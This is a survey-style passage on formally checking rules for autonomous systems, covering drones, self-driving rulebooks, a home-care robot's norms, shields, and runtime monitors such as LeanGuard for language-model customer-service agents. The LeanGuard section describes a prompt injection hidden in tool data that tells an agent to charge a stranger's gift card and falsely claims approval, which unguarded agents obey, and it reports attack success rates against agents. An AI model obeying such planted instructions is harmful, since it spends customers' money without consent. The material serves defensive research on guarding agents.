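Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, and each move has a 30% chance of taking it in a wrong direction. The designers want it to avoid a children's playground in at least 75% of runs. One algorithm checks whether the drone's optimal policies guarantee this, and the researchers report that it can handle models with tens of thousands of states. If the fastest route passes the playground too often, the drone has no such obligation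 in this logic, even though its designers want it to have one. A second algorithm then adjusts the policy until it meets the requirement. The researchers argue that an explicit obligation makes the trade-off easier to see than a change to the rewards would.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents another method for maximising reward under such a constraint. The method reaches a local maximum, so a very different policy might satisfy the constraint and achieve more reward.

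### Rulebooks

Engineers can also rank rules directly, without deriving duties from values. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, this could be the time the car spends above it. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The second measure distinguishes a light collision from a severe one, unlike the yes-or-no violations in Formal Raising.

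A rulebook gives some rules priority over others but may leave the order of two rules open. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. In one example, an obstacle partly blocks the road and the car has four options:

| Manoeuvre | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
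| Continue straight | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| Cross the lane boundary | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| Cross it by a wider route | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are not ranked against each other. Continuing straight is therefore the worst option, and crossing the boundary by the wider route is worse than crossing it by the shorter one. Squeezing past and taking the shorter route across the boundary cannot be ranked against each other, because each violates a rule that the other obeys and they tie on the only higher-priority rule. The car squeezes past if engineers rank lane keeping above clearance, and crosses the boundary if they rank clearance higher.

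Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a specification needn't settle details that nobody cares about. A verifier could confirm that the car never chooses an option worse than another available one, and the car would pass with either manoeuvre. That is fine when the manoeuvres differ slightly in clearance, but if the unranked rules protected different people, the developers would be making a moral choice by ranking them. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, after public discussion.

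Another rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an object in its own lane rather than swerve into oncoming traffic. But with only these two rules, it would also accept a severe collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that was its own fault.

### Duties in law

Legal duties combine several of these features. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, present a logic of what agents bring about, what they ought to do and how both change over time. Its models, called interpreted systems, describe each possible history as a sequence of stages. At every stage, they label some of each agent's actions as allowed, and the agent ought to take one of those. The logic can express a duty to pay interest until a loan is repaid, or a person's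 power to create new duties by accepting an offer. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas true in all such models, and that a program can always decide whether a given formula is true in all of them. They don't apply the logic to driving, but a driver who waves another car through similarly changes what both drivers may do.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which kinds of logic would be needed to formalize the EU's AI Act. The Act expresses obligations with "shall", prohibitions with "shall not" and permissions mostly with "may". Article 20 contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. Providers must ensure that high-risk AI systems comply with the Act, but if they have reason to consider that a system doesn't, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This second duty depends on what the provider believes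 rather than on whether the system complies. Other provisions involve deadlines, exceptions and vague terms such as "strictly necessary".

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested parts of the Act with LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues. It translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, so researchers can use existing theorem provers and change the logic without building a new prover. From a simplified version of Article 20 and the premise that a system fails to comply, the theorem prover derived in a dyadic logic that the provider ought to inform the authorities. They also asked whether the premises imply that the provider ought to kill everyone, and the software found a counterexample. This test is useful because the same premises contradict each other in standard deontic logic and would therefore imply even that duty.

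Duties that belong to particular agents were harder to state in logic. For one logic of agency, the software couldn't find a model to confirm that the axioms were consistent, and two simpler alternatives had mixed results. The translation into logic also raised a question like the one about rule 6 of RSS. Lawniczak and Benzmüller assumed that a provider whose system complies "must not" take corrective action, but they acknowledged that "need not" may be a better reading.

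### The distance from learned controllers

These methods may be too far from real self-driving cars to verify them. Girault's controller was modeled as a hand-drawn automaton, and the drone moves on a grid. None of the proofs covers a neural network that drives from camera images. The 2024 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas comes closest because it applies the algorithms to finite models that approximate neural policies, but its results are only as reliable as that approximation.

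Benzmüller and colleagues suggest leaving the learned system alone and checking its proposed actions before the car carries them out. A separate ethical reasoner accepts or rejects each action, so it doesn't matter whether a neural network or an ordinary program proposed it. This answers the objection well when the rule concerns distance and speed. But terms such as "reckless" or "has been given the right of way" raise the same grounding problem as manipulation did in Formal Raising, and the component that recognises them will often be a neural network too.

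Detecting violations may not require deontic logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that other researchers have written RSS rules in a temporal logic to monitor cars. Deontic logic is more useful for working out what a car should do after a violation, and for examining rules before anyone builds a car to follow them. The objection doesn't affect the second use, because a rule that ignores accidents between other cars has the same gap whether a neural network or a hand-written program follows it.

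## A home-care robot: conflicts among rules written by many people

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a gap in RSS by examining its rules before anyone built a car to follow them. Such checks are even more useful when many people write a system's rules, because each person may propose rules that are sensible by themselves but conflict with someone else's.

The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) faced this problem with a prototype care robot. The robot has wheels and an arm, and helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose its two tasks, which are assisting with a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation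 for AI Agents*, use the robot to illustrate a process for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules that a computer can check. The process has five stages:

1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users turn general principles into rules.
3. Software checks the rules for faults, and the people who wrote them make repairs.
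4. Developers build the rules into the robot's training and control software.
5. A verifier checks a model of the robot against the rules.

The team can return to an earlier stage at any point. If it can't complete a stage, for example because the people involved can't agree on the rules, it should cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it prevents the release of a robot that might violate people's norms.

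### From autonomy to a line of code

A principle such as respect for autonomy is too abstract for a robot to follow, so in the second stage the participants choose a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle. For emergency calls, the proxy is the user's assent. The participants link assent to the robot's voice recognition, which supplies a true-or-false value called humanAssents, and then write rules that use this value.

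A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*". The trigger is an event, such as a fall, and can have a guard, which is a condition that must also be true. The response is something the robot must or must not do, usually within a deadline. "Unless" clauses, called defeaters, cancel the response or replace it with another in specified circumstances. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give an example for a firefighting drone that uses most of these parts. When the camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound an alarm within 2 seconds, or else fly home. They developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found "unless" easier to read than the if-then-else of ordinary programming for rules with several exceptions.

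These are three of the rules for ALMI, in plain English:

- **R1.** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **R2.** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3.** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

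An "unless" clause sets a priority within a single rule. In R3, the lack of assent takes priority over the duty to call. But nothing ranks R2 against R3, whereas the ranking in Formal Raising covered every property.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 forbids the robot from calling until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot has to break one of the rules. Any alarm in the first two minutes causes the same conflict, because its deadline passes before the prohibition ends. An alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict, since the robot can still call between minutes 4 and 5.

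Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the prohibition as four minutes in their table of rules but three minutes in their text. If it is three minutes, only an alarm in the first minute after the fall leaves the robot no permitted moment to call. Their text describes a conflict for any alarm within three minutes of the fall, but if the alarm came after the first minute, the robot could wait for the prohibition to end and still call in time.

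Their repair shortens the prohibition to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot now always has at least a minute in which it may call. But a conscious person's refusal also binds the robot for only one minute, and after that no rule stops it from calling emergency support against their wishes.

The software found the conflict, but it couldn't determine which rule should take priority. Allowing five minutes for the call after a smoke alarm would also have given the robot time to call whenever the alarm follows the fall, but it would clearly have been less safe. It would be better to let a fire override a refusal. Someone who declines help after a fall hasn't said that they want to stay in a burning house, and the robot would still respect their refusal for the full four minutes when there is no fire.

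Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm a higher priority when they describe how developers would build the rules into the robot. The repaired rule doesn't include this priority, so the check didn't cover the behaviour they describe. Adding it would also be awkward. The robot evaluates the conditions in R3 when the fall happens, so an extra condition about smoke would not lift a prohibition already in force when the alarm sounded. The language also requires a time limit on every prohibition, so if the participants wanted a refusal to count until the user changed their mind, they would still have to choose a number of minutes.

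Shortening the prohibition doesn't remove every conflict between the two rules, either. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls and refuses help at minute 1.5, before the robot has called. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the repaired R3 forbids one until minute 2.5. The robot could avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but R2 lets it wait until minute 2.

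### A person who cannot answer

R3 also fails when the person is unconscious. An unconscious person can't assent, so humanAssents is false, just as it is for someone who refuses. The rule therefore forbids the robot to call for help for four minutes and doesn't require a call afterwards. This is an example of over-restriction, in which the rules exclude something the system is supposed to do.

Calinescu and colleagues repair it by adding a second value, userResponsive. With both repairs, the rule becomes:

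- **R3′.** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they are responsive and do not assent, in which case do not call for 1 minute.

The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask whether the person is okay and use a neural network to detect a reply. Any proof about R3′ assumes that the network's output is correct. If the network mistakes television noise for a reply, the robot treats an unconscious person as someone who is refusing help. It may call after a minute, but no rule requires it to.

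The same gap affects a user who refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later. R3′ never requires the robot to call unless it registers a new fall. Software can find such gaps only after someone has thought of the situation and described it.

### Checking pairs of rules and whole rulesets

There are two main ways to check SLEEC rules. One is to translate them into tock-CSP, a notation for systems that interact through events, in which an event called *tock* marks each unit of time. A model checker then examines the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. A rule is redundant if every robot that obeys the other rule in the pair also obeys it. This method exposed the conflict between R2 and R3.

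But rules can conflict even if no two of them do. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example that is easy to turn into three rules:

- After a fall, call support within 10 minutes.
- After calling support, leave the user within 15 minutes.
- After a fall, do not leave the user for 30 minutes.

A robot can obey any two of these. For example, it can obey the last two by never calling support. But if it obeys the first two, it has to leave by minute 25, which breaks the third.

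Feng and colleagues therefore check the whole ruleset at once. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into first-order logic, which can describe any number of events at any times. A solver called LEGOS then searches for particular sequences of events:

| Defect | The solver searches for a sequence that | The defect exists if the search |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | fails |
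| Rule that can never apply without a violation | triggers this rule and obeys all the rules | fails |
| Over-restriction | includes a desired behaviour and obeys all the rules | fails |
| Insufficiency | includes an unwanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | succeeds |

For example, a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request is redundant if other rules make the robot signal immediately and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. If those rules allow 40 minutes after the signal instead, the 30-minute rule is no longer redundant. The solver can check for over-restriction and insufficiency only if the participants also describe the desired and unwanted behaviours.

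The conflict between R2 and R3 is harder to find this way, because each rule works well in most situations. The solver has to find a sequence of events after which every possible future breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by relying on each deadline or prohibition covering an unbroken stretch of time. The solver looks for a required action whose remaining time falls entirely under prohibitions, as happened with the emergency call when the alarm sounded at minute 1. Any conflict it finds is genuine, but it misses conflicts in which no single required action is completely blocked, so finding none doesn't prove that the rules never conflict.

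The tool also has to explain its findings to people who don't read logic. When a search fails, the solver produces a proof, and the tool traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the words that caused the problem. When a search succeeds, the tool shows the sequence of events it found. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor in which people can write rules, choose which defects to check for and read these explanations.

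### Rules from nine systems

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a self-driving car and a drone that looks for tree disease. Each ruleset had 15 to 39 rules, and ALMI's was the largest. Two to five people took part in each case, including at least one technical and one non-technical expert. Across 233 rules, they found 62 problems, or about one for every four rules.

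This is good evidence that experts can easily write rules with faults they don't notice. The total includes redundant rules, though, which are often harmless. The experts also co-wrote the paper, so the study is weaker evidence about whether a nurse or a patient's family could use the tool.

A ruleset with no detected faults may still be missing a rule, because the check for insufficiency covers only the unwanted behaviours that someone has described. Calinescu and colleagues list the question of when a ruleset is sufficient as an open problem. They also want better ways to help people negotiate priorities when their values conflict.

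### Five minutes on the floor

Once the rules are ready, a verifier can check whether a robot's design follows them. Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. A model checker then compares the translation with the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because they could use the same notation to compare rules with each other and with a robot's design.

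The comparison requires a special definition of compliance. A rule that applies above a certain temperature shouldn't force engineers to install a thermometer if the robot can get the temperature from another source. So the definition treats how the robot learns about its environment differently from the actions the rules govern.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a design in which engineers have mistakenly given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The model checker finds that this design violates R3 and returns a counterexample, in which each tock is one minute:

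| Minutes after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents and the robot calls emergency support |

R3 allows four minutes, so the call is a minute late and the engineers have to revise the design. The counterexample is useful because it shows that three of the five minutes passed before the robot stopped what it was doing.

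The language assumes that values such as humanAssents are available as soon as the robot needs them. In a real home, the robot has to reach the person, ask a question and wait for an answer. It's also unclear how long an answer stays valid. Calinescu and colleagues note that some kinds of consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second.

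Like the earlier proofs, this one applies to the model. Other tools can generate the robot's code from the verified diagram, which removes one source of mismatch between the model and the robot. But the proof doesn't cover the neural networks that detect falls and interpret speech.

### Reasoning about "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate SLEEC rules without deadlines into ordinary propositional logic. In their main example, a robot must open the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. This becomes three statements:

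- If the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, the robot ought not to open them and ought to explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, the robot ought to open them.

They then show that determining whether a set of such rules implies a particular obligation is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. They prove this by turning each 3-SAT clause into a rule, so that "a or b or c" becomes "if not a then c, unless b". In the worst case, then, checking written rules is as hard as verifying a ReLU network.

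Troquard and colleagues also identify an easy case, in which every condition is negative ("the user is *not* dressed") and every obligation is positive. But they call such restrictions drastic, and none of the three ALMI rules as written would fit this case, even without their deadlines.

A robot in operation usually has a simpler problem than a verifier, because it only has to handle the current combination of conditions rather than every possible one. If it can tell whether each condition is true, it can determine its obligations in one pass through the rules.

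### Enforcing the rules at runtime

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to do this while a robot is running. The robot assists patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One component turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the room is too warm". A second applies the rules to these conditions to work out the robot's obligations. A third turns the obligations into tasks, which replace what the robot was planning to do. Developers can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

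De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four experts who had published research on SLEEC methods. The interviews improved the rules but didn't always produce agreement. One rule forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement that doesn't promote autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the latter view. The robot behaves the same way in either case, so people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the value behind it.

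To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out in advance which obligations should follow. The software gave the expected result every time. If the combinations were drawn independently, the failure rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for combinations drawn in the same way. The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they didn't measure how often a real robot would misjudge whether a patient was in pain or had given consent.

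The software added little delay. On average, the robot received its new obligations 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 of those 76 milliseconds. In further tests with 110 artificial rulesets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It was around 15 milliseconds for a ruleset about as large as one that other researchers had written for a self-driving car.

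De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one of the rules on ARI, a humanoid robot. Their rules can include time limits, but the prototype on the robot doesn't implement them yet, so it couldn't enforce ALMI's emergency rules, which conflicted only because of their time limits.

One of the nine rules also shows that the meaning of "unless" can affect a patient's safety. It applies at mealtimes when a patient isn't ready to eat:

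- Remind the patient to eat,
- unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently,
- unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform the nurse,
- unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues follow the translation by Troquard and colleagues, in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. The robot therefore alerts the nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that applies takes priority even if earlier ones don't, so the robot would alert the nurse in both cases.

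De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge a similar issue in their exercise rule, which has the robot encourage a patient before checking whether they have a physical problem. They argue that the robot's main program should handle severe problems separately. That may be reasonable, but their tests couldn't have shown whether it was, because they derived the expected results from the same interpretation of "unless".

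## Customer-service agents: the part of a policy that can be formalised

The care robot's software turned written rules into obligations while the robot was running. Companies want something similar for customer-service agents, which are language models that can use tools to look up an order, issue a refund or change a booking. A company writes a policy in ordinary English describing what its agent may do. Part of that policy protects the customer, for example by requiring the agent to get consent before charging a card.

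Nobody can currently analyse the language model itself and prove that such an agent follows its policy. The smallest model in the experiments below has 800 million parameters, almost six times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, and even transformers a tiny fraction of that size were hard to verify. A specification would also need a mathematical definition of the conversations in which the customer has agreed to a purchase, and nobody knows how to write one. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a model's written reasoning by translating each step into logic, but a valid argument in one case doesn't show what the model will do in the next.

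Most work on agents therefore takes the approach Benzmüller and colleagues suggested for cars. It leaves the model unverified and adds a runtime monitor that checks each proposed action against a specification before the agent takes it.

### Shields

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a monitor a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed shields from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment by treating the problem as a game between the system and its environment. One way to solve such a game is to mark every state that violates the specification, then keep marking states from which the environment could force the system into a marked state until there are no more to add. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of marked states.

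This lets a shield prevent failures before they become unavoidable. Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff at 3 metres per step, and braking cuts its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. The car will travel 2 + 1 = 3 metres before it stops, so if the edge is 2 metres away, it is already in a marked state and the shield has to intervene earlier.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or correct an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. The guarantee holds however the learner works, provided the model of the environment covers everything that can happen. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most shields assume the environment's dynamics are known, though developers seldom know them. Their shield needs only a set of possible transition probabilities, and guarantees that the system meets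 its specification with a chosen probability even in the worst case within that set.

No comparable model predicts what a customer will say next, so it is easier for a customer-service agent's monitor to check whether the conversation and the company's records so far justify the agent's next tool call.

### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a monitor of this kind in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules:

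- A *permit* places an action in an authorised class. LeanGuard denies any action that has no permit.
- A *requirement* adds a condition, such as that the customer owns the order.
- A *forbid* blocks an action outright, whatever the permits allow.

Let c be the context of a proposed call, which consists of the call itself, the relevant facts from the company's records and the history so far. If p₁, p₂, … are the permits that apply, r₁, r₂, … the requirements and f₁, f₂, … the forbids, LeanGuard allows the call if and only if

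(p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and (not f₁ and not f₂ and …) and c produces no error.

Rules can refer to the past through three operators. PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that a matching event happened earlier, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. For example, a refund rule might require that a customer has stayed logged in since passing an identity check. If a refund request arrives after the customer has passed the check and logged out, LeanGuard denies the refund because the SINCE condition is false, even though "ONCE passed the check" is true. A rule can also limit an operator to a time window or to events that concern one order.

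The condition about errors makes the monitor fail-closed. Suppose a rule requires that an order has not been cancelled, but the order's status is missing from the database. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call, whereas a program that checked only for a cancellation would find none and allow the call.

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the operators separately from the program that evaluates them, and proved that the two always agree. Their main theorem is that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula above under that separate definition, and that no call reaches a tool before LeanGuard allows it. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

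The theorem is about the monitor, so it would hold even if the agent chose its calls at random. If the facts LeanGuard receives are accurate and every call with real consequences passes through it, the agent can't do anything the Lean policy denies. The theorem doesn't establish whether the Lean policy matches what the company wanted.

### One exchange

In Sankar and colleagues' main example, a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. Some text in the data that a tool returns tells the agent to charge the difference to a stranger's gift card, and claims that the customer has already approved. Without a guard, the agent follows this instruction. LeanGuard evaluates the call as follows, and evaluates it again after the agent has asked the customer:

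| Condition | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the exchange tool (permit) | Yes | Yes |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has read the order's status | Yes | Yes |
| The order has arrived, with no earlier exchange | Yes | Yes |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | No | Yes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | No | Yes |
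| **Decision** | **Deny** | **Allow** |

The retail policy contains no forbids, so it is enforced entirely through requirements. LeanGuard accepts as evidence only a confirmation record tied to the particular items, payment method and state of the order. It never accepts text from a tool, so the false claim of approval has no effect. Each record works only once, so the agent can't reuse it for a different exchange or to repeat the same one.

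### What the guard achieved and what it cost

The policies for the three companies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. In one condition, a denied call returned only a notice that it had not gone through. In another, it also returned the rule the agent had broken and a hint about what to do.

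| | No guard | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes in which a model judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The figure in the first row is a minimum because Sankar and colleagues could not check consent after the fact. LeanGuard executes only the calls its rules allow, so the zeros follow from the design. Those rules also determined which calls counted as forbidden when the researchers compared LeanGuard with two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, so LeanGuard was bound to win. ToolSafe and Progent let forbidden calls through in 1.6% and 2.6% of episodes, respectively.

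Average task success fell by 3.8 percentage points without feedback, a statistically significant loss, and by 1.8 points with feedback, which is not significant. The loss was larger in the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback. This may be partly because one rule lets the agent modify each order only once. That rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls.

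With feedback, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable. In replays of 252 calls denied because of their arguments, Lean found such a change for 88 and proved that it worked, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. But someone has to define which changes preserve the customer's intention. A customer who asked for a refund on a gift card might rather wait than have the money returned to the original card.

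### An agent that may only read

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark for whether attackers can make agents misbehave. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in data from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

This happened because the agents had permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. Nobody had issued the authority or confirmations needed to book a trip, place a trade or send an email. Of 1,918 legitimate cases that agents solved only without the guard, 992 were medical cases in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient, and another 810 needed some other change that nobody had authorised. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the agents' success rate stayed at 75%, while the success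 rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

So the 12.5% mostly reflects the permissions rather than the method, and the permissions also partly explain the low attack rates. The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum level of usefulness. It would still hold under a policy without permits, where LeanGuard would deny every call.

Attacks still succeeded in 289 guarded episodes. The harm in these episodes was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement about company policy. LeanGuard did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them.

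### What the judge still found

On τ²-bench, the guarded agents broke no rule of the Lean policy, yet a language model acting as judge still found violations of the original English policy in 5.6% of episodes, or 6.5% with feedback. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 182 calls that the judge objected to in the two guarded conditions:

| Subject of the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where the Lean policy requires a confirmation | 71 |
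| Facts that LeanGuard could see and the judge could not | 37 |
| Transfer to a human employee | 23 |
| Order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
| Consent, where the Lean policy requires no confirmation | 18 |
| Other behaviour without a Lean rule | 5 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |

The judge was often wrong. For instance, it objected when agents switched on roaming for customers who were abroad according to the phone company's records. The English policy doesn't regulate the order of requests either. The remaining 46 calls, about a quarter, concern transfers, consent or other matters for which the Lean policy has no rule.

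Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Such a check can look up whether an order has arrived, but no database field records whether an agent could have solved a customer's problem itself, so the check can't determine whether the agent handed the customer to a human too early.

Another gap they found concerns exchanges. The shop allows one exchange per order, so the agent should collect all the items a customer wants to exchange before it starts. An agent that exchanges the first item immediately satisfies every Lean rule but leaves the customer unable to exchange a second. A shield is meant to detect such dead ends in advance, but detecting this one would require knowing what the customer was going to ask for.

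The 71 disputes about consent are harder to interpret. LeanGuard had a matching confirmation for each one, but in these experiments the confirmations came from another language model, not from a customer clicking on a screen. Some of them were wrong, including one that ignored the customer's spending limit. This is another instance of the grounding problem, and Sankar and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover the step from free conversation to a record of consent.

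The judge's figures are rough estimates. The judge was the largest of the five tested models, so it graded its own episodes, and the same model played the customers. It may also have missed violations. Sankar and colleagues list other limits, including that they used one family of models, English tasks and simulated customers, and that their proofs would not catch a mistake in the Lean policy itself.

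The three rows of the results table are therefore not equally reliable. With the guard, the number of forbidden calls is exactly zero under the Lean rules, but the figure for unguarded agents is only a lower bound. The benchmark scores task success by a fixed procedure. Only the last row covers the whole English policy, and it depends on a judge that was often wrong. On this benchmark, performance is easier to measure than compliance with the full policy.

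### Translating policies into logic

A language model drafted the Lean rules from the English policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Other groups have tried to automate more of this step, partly because guardrails that read a policy as plain text can be unreliable. Reordering a set of logical formulas doesn't change its meaning, but *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one type of plain-text guardrail changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the same rules appeared in a different order.

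The best-documented system is Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Unlike LeanGuard, it examines what a chatbot says. Language models translate a company's policy into variables and rules for an SMT solver, and later translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. The solver then determines whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates this with a park's admission prices. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the price is $35.75, so the chatbot says no. But visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each, worth a dollar each towards admission. Using credits lowers the discount to 25% and raises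 the price before tax to $38.125. If the senior buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, the total with tax is just under $35.34. The solver finds this case and reports that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy.

An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 questions and answers about written policies. It approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers and 10 of 558 incorrect ones, so 5.6% of its 179 approvals were wrong. The researchers report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. In ordinary verification, a sound tool makes no wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100% on the researchers' measure, which they acknowledge rewards abstention.

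*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS's announcement of the general release, advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In An and colleagues' test, 42.4% of the service's decisions were right, because it withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. They defend this trade-off because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee, whereas a wrong approval may promise a customer something false. This is reasonable for a bank, but it means that most correct answers still need revision or an employee's review.

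The wrong approvals probably come from errors in translation, not from the solver's deductions. To reduce these errors, An and colleagues had three models translate each answer and accepted only translations that agreed. This cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

### Who checks the translation

No human reviewed the policies in that test. In a separate case study, An and colleagues had a person spend several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy. The number of wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, the reviewer had seen about two thirds of the test cases while making corrections. Even if all the cases had been new, 20 approvals without an error would be too few to rule out a true error rate as high as 14%.

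The corrections are more informative than the percentages. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to passengers who don't take a flight that operated, and much later it grants refunds to passengers whom the airline refuses to board. People read the second rule as an exception, but the translation made both rules strict, so they contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding. The policy also offers refunds for delays of at least five hours, but no translator could determine whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, because the airline hadn't decided that in writing.

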